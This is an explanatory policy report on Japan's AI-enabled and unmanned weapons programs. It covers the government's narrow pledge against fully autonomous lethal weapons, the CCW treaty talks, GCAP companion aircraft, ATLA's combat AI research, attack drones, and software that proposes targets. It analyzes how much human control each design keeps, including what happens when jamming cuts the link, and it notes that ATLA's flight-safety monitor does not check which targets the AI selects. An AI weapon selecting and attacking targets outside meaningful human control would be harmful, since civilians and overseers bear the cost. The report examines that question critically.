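# Japan's AI-enabled and unmanned weapons programs and the question of human control

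## The defense buildup and Japan's pledge on fully autonomous weapons

Japan's armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), consist of an army, a navy and an air force under the Ministry of Defense. Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war, and postwar governments have read it as allowing force only in self-defense. Under the resulting "exclusively defense-oriented policy", Japan uses force only after an attack, and only the minimum it needs. Within these limits, Japan is now developing and buying unmanned aircraft, vessels and vehicles. Some of them carry weapons, and some will rely on artificial intelligence (AI). The government says it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement at all. Which weapons this pledge rules out depends largely on what the government counts as "involvement".

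Three documents that the cabinet approved on December 16, 2022 set Japan's current defense policy. The National Security Strategy, which Japan's Ministry of Defense calls the supreme national security policy document, covers about ten years. The National Defense Strategy sets the military objectives and the ways of reaching them. The Ministry of Defense's *Defense Buildup Program* (2022) specifies the equipment, units and funding for meeting those objectives in fiscal years 2023 to 2027. The government plans to revise all three by the end of 2026, and a draft for the next program includes plans for about 52,000 unmanned systems.

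"Unmanned defense capabilities" are one of seven priorities in the program. The others are long-range missiles, air and missile defense, operations across domains such as space and cyberspace, command and intelligence, transport, and the stocks and hardened facilities that would let the SDF keep fighting. The unmanned systems the ministry wants to buy include long-endurance surveillance drones, surface vessels that work alongside warships, underwater vehicles, and ground vehicles to help guard bases. It also wants attack drones that can search for and identify people, vehicles and ships from the air and strike them quickly. Drones are to take over the work of the army's combat and observation helicopters. Within about ten years, the ministry wants the SDF to be better at controlling many unmanned systems at once.

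The program comes to about ¥43 trillion over five years. Its chapter on spending does not divide that sum among the seven priorities. The procurement table commits Japan to 12 destroyers and 40 F-35A fighters but gives no quantities for unmanned aircraft, vessels or vehicles. The Diplomat (2023) put drone spending in fiscal 2023, the program's first year, at ¥182.7 billion ($1.37 billion). Under the previous plans, from December 2018, Japan's main commitment in this field was a single costly type, the American Global Hawk surveillance aircraft.

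The government's case for unmanned weapons starts with security in the region. Japan is building up its defenses in response to the growing threat from China, North Korea and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons, as The Diplomat reported in *Japan Approves 9.4 Percent Increase in Defense Spending for FY2025* (2024). The SDF has to do this while the population ages. In the program, the ministry wrote that it saw "no prospect of an increase in the number of recruits" and promised more automation. It also wants to keep its losses low. The National Defense Strategy adds that unmanned equipment is often cheaper than manned equipment and can operate for long periods without a break, according to The Japan Times (2024). Most of these reasons do not require a weapon that chooses its own targets, since a remotely piloted drone also keeps its pilot out of danger. The shortage of people is the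 exception, because a drone that needs a full-time pilot on the ground saves little labor, and one operator cannot steer twenty drones by hand.

### Autonomy and the human role

Autonomy is a machine's ability to perform a function without a person directing each step. It is best described function by function, because a weapon can be autonomous in some functions but not others. In navigation, software keeps the machine on its route and away from obstacles. In search, it scans camera or radar data for objects that look like targets, such as landing craft. Target selection is choosing which object to strike. Attack is releasing the weapon or, for a one-way drone, making the final dive. Few people object to a drone that flies itself home when its radio link fails. The international dispute is about target selection and attack.

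In those two functions a person can have one of three roles:

- **Approving each attack.** Software may find a target and propose it, but the weapon does not fire until an operator agrees.
- **Supervising with the power to stop.** The weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. How much this power is worth depends on the speed of the engagement and on whether the communications link holds.
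- **Only switching the weapon on.** A commander decides to launch it, perhaps with a set area and time limit, and has no part in what it then attacks.

### The pledge of May 2024

Japan set out its position on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) most fully in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024), submitted on May 24, 2024. The ministry takes the international discussion to be about weapons that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. Japan proposed a similar description in 2023 with Australia, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

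Japan's pledge covers only "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement", which it says it has no intention of developing. It had already taken this position in March 2019, when its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Nobushige Takamizawa, told a meeting in Geneva that Japan had not developed fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to, according to *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019).

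The pledge refers only to developing such weapons, so it does not by itself cover buying one abroad. In the ministry's view, lethal weapons with no human involvement have "at least in the present moment" not necessarily reached the point where they can comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Better technology could remove that objection. In the same paper, Japan made a more general promise, with no such time limit, not to research, develop or operate weapons whose use domestic or international law forbids.

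Japan goes further in what it thinks should not be permitted internationally, naming use as well as development. It lists weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or could not be used lawfully for some other reason. Existing law already prohibits these. It then adds lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely without human involvement, which it further describes as lacking "an appropriate level of human judgment" and as impossible to operate within a responsible chain of command. It is unclear whether these descriptions explain what "without human involvement" means or add further conditions. On the first reading, lacking appropriate human judgment would be enough for a weapon to be banned, while on the second, the ban would apply only to a weapon that met every condition. The Japanese-language summary by Japan's delegation to the Conference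 on Disarmament, *自律型致死兵器システム（ＬＡＷＳ）に関する国際的な議論の現状* (2025), has the same ambiguity.

The ministry also argues that weapons with some autonomous functions can reduce human error, improve compliance with the law and save manpower, provided they operate under appropriate human judgment and a responsible chain of command. It would restrict such weapons rather than ban them. States would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, for instance through mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. The ministry does not want to draw the line by degree of autonomy alone because, it says, autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing. It also asks states to discuss the wider military use of AI, such as decision-support tools, separately from LAWS. Software that recommends targets to a commander who then decides would therefore fall outside the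 pledge.

Of the three human roles, approving each attack would clearly count as "involvement", and supervising with the power to stop the weapon very probably would too. It is harder to say whether switching the weapon on would count. The person who launches a weapon is involved in some sense. Limits on target type, time and area also make most sense for weapons that pick their own targets after launch, and Japan treats at least some such weapons as acceptable. The ministry wants human involvement considered across a weapon's whole life cycle, which could include the people who design and test it. But it also asks that commanders and operators know enough about a weapon to exercise judgment and make it work as they intend. On this reading, a commander who knows what a drone will attack and confines it to a stretch of sea where only enemy ships are sailing could count as involved, but one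 who releases it with little idea of what it will find probably could not.

The paper does not distinguish between these two commanders. The ministry wrote that what makes involvement "meaningful" may vary with the weapon, how the military uses it and future technology. That leaves the matter to Japan's domestic rules, mainly a June 2025 guideline on research and development of equipment that uses AI and a November 2026 policy called the Defense AI Vision.

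### The campaigners' objection

Taken literally, the phrase "completely without human involvement" bans almost no weapons, because nearly every weapon involves a human decision to deploy it. A military would also have little use for a system that no person had ordered, launched or switched on.

Campaigners want to close this gap with a positive requirement for human control. Human Rights Watch (2019) observed that Japan often says it has "no plans" to acquire fully autonomous weapons and stresses meaningful human control, yet does not support negotiating a treaty. The organization wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force, which it considers equivalent to a ban on weapons that lack it. Under such a rule, a weapon would be illegal if people had too little control over it, even if they had some. The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan (AAR Japan), a Japanese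 member of the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, also defines these weapons more broadly than the government does. Its *Accelerate International Deliberations to Ban Killer Robots* (2015) describes killer robots as weapons that can select targets and attack them "without human judgments". A drone that a soldier switches on, and that then picks its own target, fits this definition but might well fall outside the government's pledge.

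The campaigners' standard is also somewhat vague. In 2025, diplomats were still asking whether human control has to be direct, a question Human Rights Watch (2025) addressed in a statement to the Geneva talks.

The government replies that the terms are not yet settled enough for a precise rule. The foreign ministry wrote that states use "control", "judgment" and "supervision" in several senses each and disagree about which to adopt. It would rather build consensus on a "human-centric" principle first and then compare practical measures. This is a fair account of the diplomacy but a weaker answer to the objection about the pledge, because Japan could state what it requires of its own weapons without waiting for other states to agree.

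### The dispute over a treaty

States discuss LAWS mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Japan wants the discussions to stay in the CCW. In the 2024 paper, it wrote that the outcome needs "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", and that rules will be effective only if the states with advanced technology take part. It would accept codes of conduct, guidelines or political declarations. In a working paper for the CCW parties, Japan (2025) again called for effective rules under the convention and did not ask for a treaty.

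Japan has a strategic reason to want its neighbors in any protocol, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), argues that a protocol without those neighbors would restrict Japan and leave the weapons around it unregulated. Human Rights Watch answered a similar worry in 2019 by pointing to the bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, which Japan joined although China, Russia and the United States did not. Under the consensus rule, moreover, each of the states whose participation Japan wants can prevent the rules from becoming strict, a drawback that Japan tends to pass over.

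Japan's votes at the United Nations are more consistent with this position than they may seem. In December 2023 it joined the rest of the G7 in voting for the General Assembly's first resolution on LAWS, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General and did not commit anyone to a treaty. The second, in December 2024, created a new forum for discussion and passed by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) took the margin as a reason to open treaty negotiations. A third passed by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in December 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). On October 29, 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further, voting 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions to call on the CCW parties to move to negotiations. Japan was not among the opponents, which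 Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, with China abstaining.

In early September nearly 130 countries accepted a text defining LAWS, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is a shared description, not a binding legal definition. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes it as covering weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time of the attack. The text also calls for a responsible human chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, and a way to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Much of this matches what Japan proposed in 2024.

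The CCW's review conference then met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a new protocol at once. The United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to update and that no one had shown a need for new legal limits.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
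|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-country proposal | A new protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| United States' proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Decision adopted | A document whose legal force is left open | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The compromise came in the early hours of November 21. Countries have two years to propose rules that could be binding or optional, as NPR reported in *Killer robots* (2026). The mandate does not contain the word "negotiate", but it goes further than the previous one, which required only elements of a possible document. The experts must now write the document itself and recommend, by consensus, whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

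Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Before the decision, it had pointed out that the September text mostly restates general principles of humanitarian law. The committee wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behavior no one can predict. The text includes neither prohibition, though the second had wide support.

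Japan took part in the conference, but as of November 23 Nihon Jiji Shimbun had found no published record of what the Japanese delegation said. The experts meet again on March 1, 2027. The United States has now formally stated that it prefers a non-binding document.

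## Unmanned aircraft for the GCAP fighter and research on autonomous vehicles

Japan is working on an unmanned aircraft that would accompany its next fighter into combat. It is building the fighter with the United Kingdom and Italy under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Global Combat Air Programme*, the three countries share technology, costs and risks, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, IHI and Mitsubishi Electric take part for Japan. The fighter is due to enter service in 2035, according to The Express Tribune's *UK, Italy and Japan seal $6.1 billion deal for next-generation fighter jet* (2026).

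Kington (2026) reported in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* that the partners gave their main contractors a £4.6 billion ($6.1 billion) development contract in early July 2026. Ryall (2026) reported in *Why Japan's fighter jet future looks 'more optimistic' with Canada's entry* that Canada had entered the program. By October, Britain favored admitting Germany, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Großbritannien befürwortet Deutschlands Einstieg in Japans Kampfjetprojekt GCAP*.

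Money is the main difficulty. In March, *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future warplane* (Chavez, 2026) described delays and reports that costs had tripled. The ministry still requested ¥234 billion for the fighter in its fiscal 2027 budget, plus further sums to be settled later. On November 28, the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that Japan was considering a smaller contribution to hold down the cost of its next five-year defense program, according to *Μείωση της χρηματοδοτικής συμμετοχής της στο μαχητικό 6ης γενιάς GCAP* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). That plan is still in preparation.

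### How a pilot directs an unmanned aircraft

The industry's names for an unmanned aircraft that flies with a fighter are "loyal wingman" and "collaborative combat aircraft". "Companion" will do here. Suppose a fighter pilot detects an unknown aircraft approaching and wants a companion to deal with it:

1. The pilot assigns the task, for example to intercept that aircraft, using a screen in the cockpit.
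2. The companion's software works out a route and changes it as the other aircraft moves.
3. The companion tracks the aircraft with its own sensors and sends the data to the pilot and to other companions.
4. If the companion carries missiles, it either asks the pilot for permission to fire or fires when its software judges the moment right.

Software can handle the second and third steps entirely while the pilot still makes the decision in the fourth. A person could also steer an aircraft by remote control while its software fired at whatever the radar detected. How well an aircraft flies itself is therefore a poor guide to its authority to attack. But once an aircraft can find, follow and get into position behind a target, letting it fire takes little more engineering. From the outside, a companion aircraft that needs permission to fire may look exactly like one that does not.

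The Ministry of Defense's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA), which develops and buys equipment, has flight-tested the earlier steps. With older methods, an operator had to set the points an unmanned aircraft would pass through, which made it slow to react. In ATLA's research on remotely operated support aircraft, the pilot sends a mission and the aircraft generates its own path. A helicopter stood in for the fighter, and its crew directed an experimental aircraft on missions against a simulated enemy. Tests in October 2025 produced data on five-aircraft formations and the pilot's workload, according to Defence Blog's *Japan evaluates autonomous flight-path technology*. ATLA assumes for now that a pilot gives the commands, but notes that the same design would suit an AI commander. ATLA does not mention firing weapons in its account of the tests.

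### What Japan has decided about a companion

In 2021 the ministry was already aiming for a companion aircraft by about 2035, but it had not yet decided the aircraft's capabilities. In an early concept, each fighter would lead three drones that flew ahead and found targets for the fighter's missiles. The drones would later carry their own air-to-air missiles, according to Shephard Media's *Japan to develop UAV that works alongside F-X*.

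The current project dates from an August 2025 ministry evaluation. The ministry plans an aircraft capable of "various kinds of combat", with concept design in fiscal 2026 to 2028 and service from fiscal 2035, when the first production fighters are due. It did not set a total cost because it wanted to stay free to work with foreign partners or buy a better ready-made product. It also noted that the figure could become a bargaining point in talks with other countries.

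The ministry made its clearest choice of 2026 in its fiscal 2027 budget request, published on August 31, which proposes to begin full-scale research and development of a companion aircraft with decoy and electronic-warfare functions. A decoy draws the enemy's attention or fire away from the fighter, and electronic warfare includes jamming radars and radios. The companion is to "judge autonomously" while working with the next fighter and other aircraft. The request does not mention missiles or permission to fire, but it does not rule out arming the aircraft later. It also does not specify a design or manufacturer.

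The companion aircraft is a national project with its own budget line, and it has so far not been part of the three-country development work. But it is closely tied to GCAP. ATLA's office for the next fighter runs both projects, and a ministry committee reviewed their progress together in December 2025, as Zona Militar reported. Britain is separately assessing its need for unmanned aircraft, according to Defense Advancement's *International Partnership Developing Future Combat Aircraft*. Kington (2025) reported in *GCAP fighter jet designers push to keep weapons, drone options open* that the fighter's designers want it to work with a variety of companions.

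Companies are therefore offering their own designs. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries showed two concepts in October 2024, one of them shaped like a missile, and Britain's BAE Systems has a separate one, according to the defense publication Janes. Mitsubishi's other concept has an internal payload compartment. The company's promotional video shows two companion drones working with crewed fighters and a jet resembling China's J-20 being shot down, according to The EurAsian Times' *"Shooting Down" J-20 Stealth Jet-Like Platform, Japan's Mitsubishi Unveils Combat Support Drone*. The video reflects what Mitsubishi hopes to sell, and the ministry may ask for something different.

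Japan could also use a foreign aircraft. Its air force has agreed to work with Australia on the MQ-28A Ghost Bat to learn how crewed and unmanned aircraft operate together, according to Kadidal's *Japan, Australia to co-operate on MQ-28A to advance JASDF manned-unmanned teaming*. Boeing has since offered Japan the aircraft, Air Data News reported, but the ministry did not include a purchase in its fiscal 2027 budget request.

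The table covers the companion aircraft and the research that feeds into it. ATLA sponsors all of these projects, and it sponsors the AI research jointly with the US Department of Defense. Janes reported that Subaru delivered the test aircraft. The other figures come from the ministry's 2021 evaluation of the teaming study and a government summary of the fiscal 2026 draft budget.

| Project | Maker | Period | Money | Functions described as autonomous | Weapon release |
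|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated support aircraft | Subaru, eight test aircraft | Research since 2019, delivery in July 2025 | Not stated | Generating a route, flying in formation, landing | Nothing stated |
| Study of teaming with fighters | Not stated | Fiscal 2022 to 2026 | About ¥9.8 billion | Coordination with a fighter | Nothing stated |
| Japan–US AI research | Not stated | From December 2023 | Not stated | Determining the aircraft's behavior | Nothing stated |
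| Combat-support AI | ATLA's own laboratory | Tests planned to fiscal 2030 | Not stated | Combat decisions, including radar use and firing | A firing function, with no word on who authorizes it |
| Companion aircraft | Not chosen | Concept design from fiscal 2026, service in fiscal 2035 | ¥4.8 billion for 2026; ¥9.7 billion or more requested for 2027 | Understanding the situation and deciding what to do | Nothing stated |

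ATLA also gave Boeing's Japanese subsidiary a contract worth about ¥155 million to simulate a combat-support aircraft, according to Asian Military Review's *Boeing Japan Secures ATLA Contract for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Simulations*.

### Software that makes a pilot's decisions

ATLA described its most ambitious research in a November 2025 presentation, *航空装備研究所における戦闘支援AIの実現に向けた研究の現在* (the current state of research on combat-support AI). The research aims to produce an AI that decides at least as well as a pilot in air combat. ATLA is using reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to good results by trying them many times in simulation. The method suits air combat because a pilot often learns only later whether a turn was good.

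ATLA divides the work among several AIs. One sets the plan for the whole team, and others decide what each aircraft should do. Below them, one AI flies the aircraft, and another operates the radar and fires. Each AI sends its planned actions to the others and to people. ATLA wants the software to explain itself, for example by reporting that it expects to shoot down a particular aircraft. To collect ideas, ATLA has run public contests in which participants submit AIs for a simplified air battle. The fourth, in 2025, had about 1,700 participants.

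The AI's inputs include the number of missiles remaining, so ATLA is preparing software for an armed aircraft even though the 2027 request mentions only decoy and electronic-warfare functions. A pilot might still decide whether to fire, since the AI could calculate the best moment for a launch and then wait for the pilot to agree. ATLA has not said whether the AI would need a pilot's agreement.

ATLA acknowledges that the calculations inside such an AI are too complex for its designers to predict everything it will do. It is therefore developing a safety device that monitors the aircraft in flight. If the AI is about to endanger the flight, the device disconnects it and hands control to a simpler program whose reliability ATLA has established in advance. ATLA gives the example of an aircraft about to hit the ground. The device must act early enough to prevent the crash, but not so early that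 it needlessly interrupts the mission. The plan runs to fiscal 2030 and includes flight tests and simulated contests against human pilots.

This device protects the aircraft, and ATLA does not describe a similar check on targets. As described, the device would not stop an AI that is flying safely from attacking the wrong aircraft.

Japan's Ministry of Defense and the US Department of Defense signed an arrangement on December 22, 2023 for a joint AI research project called Overwhelming Response through Collaborative Autonomy, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research*. The arrangement followed a December 2022 joint statement on cooperation over Japan's next fighter. FlightGlobal reported that ATLA confirmed the arrangement in a short statement. Janes (2023) quoted ATLA as saying that the AI "will be used to determine the behaviour of unmanned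 aircraft". Neither government's announcement specifies whether "behaviour" means only maneuvers or also includes attacks.

### The case for the companion and the doubts

The ministry's main argument for unmanned companions is that neighboring countries have more combat aircraft than Japan, and the 2025 evaluation presents companions as a way to make up the difference. They could also fly where the risk of being shot down is too high for a crew, or make maneuvers that a human body could not withstand. Shephard Media's *Japan's FY2027 budget bets on stand-off systems to offset demographic decline* describes the whole budget request as partly a response to the shortage of recruits.

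Directing more companions also makes human control harder, because the pilot has less time for each. ATLA treats this workload as a serious problem and measured it in the 2025 tests. The ministry's answer is "highly autonomous" awareness and judgment, which would take decisions away from the pilot. This need not weaken human control if the software takes over flying the companions and the pilot still decides on attacks. But a pilot who must approve several attacks while flying a fighter in combat may still approve them without really checking. Neither the evaluation nor ATLA's presentation sets a limit on how many companions one pilot may direct.

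If Japan, Britain and Italy each fly their own unmanned companion aircraft, a pilot from one country might one day direct an aircraft that another country built under different rules on firing. This concern is an inference from the separate national programs, and the partners have not publicly disagreed about it. The ministry's evaluation discusses joint development with foreign partners at some length but does not settle the question.

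Outsiders also have little information to work with. The Japan Times reported that ministry officials themselves will screen research on combat-support drones under the June 2025 guideline, and the results will depend on how much data companies disclose. Spending details are incomplete too. The opposition Constitutional Democratic Party of Japan calculated in *防衛整備計画計43兆円の内、当初内訳が示された主な事業の合計額* that the government had published no breakdown for about ¥12.9 trillion of the ¥43 trillion defense program.

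### When jamming cuts the link

If the pilot tells an armed companion aircraft to attack an approaching bomber and the enemy jams the link before the aircraft fires, what the aircraft does next depends on how its designers programmed it.

If the companion lost its link, it could break off and fly home. This is the most cautious design, but an enemy with a good jammer could send every companion home. It could also stay with its weapons locked until the link returned, and keep tracking the bomber or act as a decoy. A less cautious design would let it attack that one bomber, as long as it had not lost track of the bomber and a time limit had not passed. The least cautious would let it go on to attack any other aircraft that matched a stored description of the enemy.

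The first two designs require the pilot to approve each attack. Attacking the assigned bomber is harder to classify. It resembles a guided missile after launch, since a person chose the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack if the "bomber" turns out to be an airliner. The September 2026 text makes an exception for attacks whose target and time people choose, and this attack may not qualify because the software might choose the time. In the last design, the software also chooses the later targets, though Japan's government could still argue that the pilot's original order was a form of human involvement.

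Japan has not said publicly which design it wants. In the 2025 evaluation, the ministry requires a network connection between the companion aircraft and the fighter but does not discuss losing that connection, and it cites the pilot's workload as the reason for autonomous judgment. In its flight-test research, ATLA assumes that the pilot can send commands. In its presentation on combat AI, it does not list a lost link among the reasons for disconnecting the AI. On this point, the fiscal 2027 request contains only the phrase about judging autonomously.

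This silence matters less for the companion aircraft in that request than it would for an armed one, because a decoy that loses its link can continue as a decoy without killing anyone. If Japan later adds missiles, it will have to choose among these designs, and the software for independent combat decisions may already exist by then.

### Vehicles on land and at sea

ATLA's other vehicles are mostly at an earlier stage. The table draws on the ministry's evaluations of a ground vehicle and an underwater surveillance module, and on the fiscal 2027 request. The project descriptions name no manufacturers. "Unpriced" means the ministry asked for a project without giving a sum, because the amount depends on the new defense documents.

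| Project | Period | Money | Functions described as autonomous | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road ground vehicle that works with drones | Fiscal 2026 to 2030 | About ¥8.7 billion | Driving long distances; drones taking off from and landing on the vehicle | "Attack support", with nothing stated on weapon release |
| Small general-purpose ground vehicle | Requested for fiscal 2027 | ¥9.5 billion or more | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
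| Study of self-navigating transport ships | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Unpriced | Navigation | Nothing stated |
| Long-endurance underwater vehicle | Fiscal 2019 to 2024 | ¥5.9 billion | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Surveillance module for underwater vehicles | From fiscal 2022 | ¥4.1 billion | Classifying targets in camera images | Nothing stated |
| Search and attack modules for underwater vehicles | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Unpriced | Nothing stated | Attacks on underwater and surface targets, with nothing stated on who authorizes them |
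| Missile-launch module for underwater vehicles | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Unpriced | Nothing stated | Long-range missiles, with nothing stated on who authorizes a launch |

The ministry wants land vehicles that can carry supplies and scout across large areas. It also lists "attack support" among their tasks, which could mean anything from spotting targets to carrying weapons. The only self-navigating surface vessels in the request are transport ships. The ministry expects a shortage of sailors and wants to keep civilian shipping available to the SDF.

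The underwater projects raise the harder questions about control. The ministry first presented these vehicles as a way to scout waters that crewed ships could not easily enter. The surveillance module already includes software to classify what its cameras record. The new modules would add weapons, including missiles that strike from beyond the enemy's reach. These modules are still at the research stage, and Japan has not announced an order for a missile-carrying underwater vehicle.

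Such an underwater vehicle would normally be out of radio contact, because seawater blocks most radio signals. It could come near the surface to receive an order to fire, which would keep a person involved in the decision but may reveal its position. Alternatively, its commanders could set the target and the conditions for firing before it left port, perhaps days before an attack. The ministry has not said which approach it intends to use.

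Shao Yongling, a military commentator on Chinese state television, doubts that the project is practical. Shao argued that no country has yet armed an underwater drone with long-range missiles and that such vehicles have limited communications and sensors, according to 千龙网's *军情时间到丨搭建无人化作战体系 日本计划研发战术AI卫星* (2026). Chinese state television has an interest in belittling a Japanese weapon, but the point about communications is sound, and the ministry's assessment partly supports it. When the ministry proposed the surveillance module, it wrote that underwater vehicles operated only beneath or close to a ship.

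## Attack drones in large numbers and software that proposes targets

Attack drones differ most in how they get their target. An operator flies a steered drone until it hits, watching through its camera. With a homing drone, a person marks a vehicle on a screen or enters the coordinates of a building, and software guides the drone from there. With a searching drone, a person chooses only an area and a type of target, such as landing craft, and the drone attacks whatever its software recognizes as a match.

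The same airframe could be used for a steered, homing or searching drone, because the differences are mostly in the software and the radio link. A steered drone needs its link until impact, and a homing drone needs it only until someone has marked the target. Searching drones can operate without a link after launch, so jamming gives a military a reason to move toward them.

### What Japan is buying

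The Ministry of Defense's fiscal 2027 budget request includes several kinds of attack and interceptor drones. As with the vehicles, items listed as "unpriced" depend on the new defense documents.

| Drone | Amount requested | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones, types I to III | ¥36.3 billion or more | Circling in the air and quickly destroying people and vehicles |
| Ship-launched attack drone | Unpriced | Attacking enemy ships |
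| Low-cost long-range drone, to be developed | Unpriced | Flying alongside long-range missiles |
| Modular drone | Unpriced | A trial of adding an attack function |
| Interceptor drone | ¥7.6 billion or more | Shooting down enemy drones cheaply |

The request does not specify who or what picks the target for any of these drones. The small attack drones are meant to "loiter", but that description fits all three kinds. An operator could study the video from a circling drone and choose a truck, or software could choose it.

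The type of target is a better clue to whether a drone needs to search for itself. A runway doesn't move, so staff can enter its coordinates before launch, and a long-range drone doesn't need to search for it. A ship will have moved by the time a drone arrives, so either an operator with a working link must pick it out or the drone's software must recognize it. The technical case for autonomous search is therefore strongest for Japan's anti-ship drones. Interceptors also have to react fast, but a mistake usually does less harm when the target is another drone with nobody aboard.

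So far, most of the money specified for unmanned aircraft is for surveillance. The ministry is requesting ¥292.2 billion for 17 MQ-9B long-endurance aircraft, about eight times the part of its small attack drone request that has a stated price. It is also requesting ¥11.3 billion for drones that collect information on targets.

### SHIELD

Many of these aircraft are meant to work together in a coastal defense plan called SHIELD ("Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense"). The ministry put ¥100.1 billion toward it in fiscal 2026 and intends to build it during fiscal 2027, according to its March 2026 slides, *防衛力の変革の方向性②* (the direction of defense reform). That is about 1 percent of the record defense budget the cabinet approved in December 2025 (Yamaguchi, 2025, *Japan's Cabinet OKs record defense budget that aims to deter China*).

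Thousands of unmanned systems would attack warships and landing forces before they reached Japanese shores, according to Japan Today's *Japan rethinks defense strategy as Ukraine drone war redefines deterrence*. In the fiscal 2027 request, the ministry describes unmanned systems as a way to "absorb" the enemy's attacks at sea while long-range missiles are also used. An invading fleet that fires its interceptors at cheap drones has fewer left to use against the missiles.

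A landing is also the situation in which Japan could most easily justify using searching drones, because the area is limited and the targets are warships and landing craft. But fishing boats and ferries use the same waters, and some crews may not have left in time. An invader would also jam radio links heavily, making it hard for operators to correct a mistake.

The ministry is clearly interested in what software can do under those conditions. In the March slides, it cites Ukrainian drones that were trained to recognize the weak points of particular aircraft and selected, without human input, which to attack and where to hit them. It does not present this example as a specification for SHIELD. The ministry also wants AI at the front line so that units can keep fighting if the network fails, but it does not explain whether that AI could choose targets or would only help soldiers who are cut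 off from headquarters.

### The draft for 52,000 systems

The plan that may follow SHIELD would be much larger. In September 2026, the news agency Kyodo described a preliminary draft of the next Defense Buildup Program, which would cover five years from fiscal 2027. The ministry was considering a target of about 52,000 unmanned systems, according to Kyodo's sources in Japan Today's *Japan mulls 52,000 unmanned systems target in 5-year defense buildup*. The draft puts the cost of AI and unmanned capabilities at about ¥7 trillion, which is six times the figure in the current plan and roughly a tenth of the ¥70 trillion to ¥80 trillion in total defense spending that officials expect over the period.

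About 50,000 of the systems would be aircraft:

| Aircraft | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Long-range attacks on ground targets | 10,000 |
| Use against ships | 1,300 |
| Intelligence gathering and surveillance | 7,500 |
| Not explained | 31,200 |

The three groups that Kyodo described account for less than 40 percent of the aircraft. The fiscal 2027 request suggests that small attack drones and interceptors make up much of the remainder, but the remainder could also include decoys, transport drones or training aircraft. In *日本防卫计划草案披露* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, the commentator Wei Dongxu guessed that a very large number of small and medium drones would go mainly to Japan's army. CCTV also reported that the draft includes about 200 underwater vehicles for laying mines and using long-range missiles. Most of the roughly 2,000 systems that are not aircraft remain unexplained.

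The gap matters for human control because 31,000 drones that search for targets would make Japan one of the main test cases for the international debate, while the same number of interceptors and supply drones would raise few questions about who chooses human targets.

The cabinet had not adopted the plan as of December 4, 2026, so the numbers could still change. CCTV's *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026) reports that the government hopes to finish revising the three security documents on December 18, after an expert panel delivers its report. The governing Liberal Democratic Party only began debating the revision on November 11, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

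### Software that proposes targets

Thousands of drones and sensors would produce more information than headquarters staff could read. In its fiscal 2027 request, the ministry therefore asks for a decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command, which has directed operations across the army, navy and air force since March 2025. The system would combine and analyze data to help staff follow a battle and select targets. The ministry wants to introduce it quickly using existing foreign technology while strengthening Japanese alternatives. It has not given a price for the system.

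The ministry's Defense Science and Technology Board, an advisory body that does not speak for the ministry, explained how an American system of this type works in *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026). Lattice, made by the US company Anduril, goes through roughly these steps:

1. It merges data from crewed and unmanned equipment into one picture of the battle.
2. Image-recognition software identifies possible targets.
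3. Predictive software estimates what the enemy intends, which targets matter most and how likely an attack is to succeed.
4. The system proposes targets.
5. Once someone has decided, it sends the decision to the weapons.

Only the final decision is left to a person.

Japan has been looking at a competing product, the Maven Smart System from the US company Palantir. Maven analyzes and ranks targets and suggests strategies, according to the OECD's *Japan Considers Palantir AI for Military Command and Control* (2026), a machine-written digest of press reports. Japan's Joint Staff has also been developing its own command software with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries since fiscal 2024. The SDF expects to start using it around the end of fiscal 2026, so Japan has little practical experience with such systems yet. The board wants a Japanese system because it considers command software too central to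 national defense to leave under foreign control.

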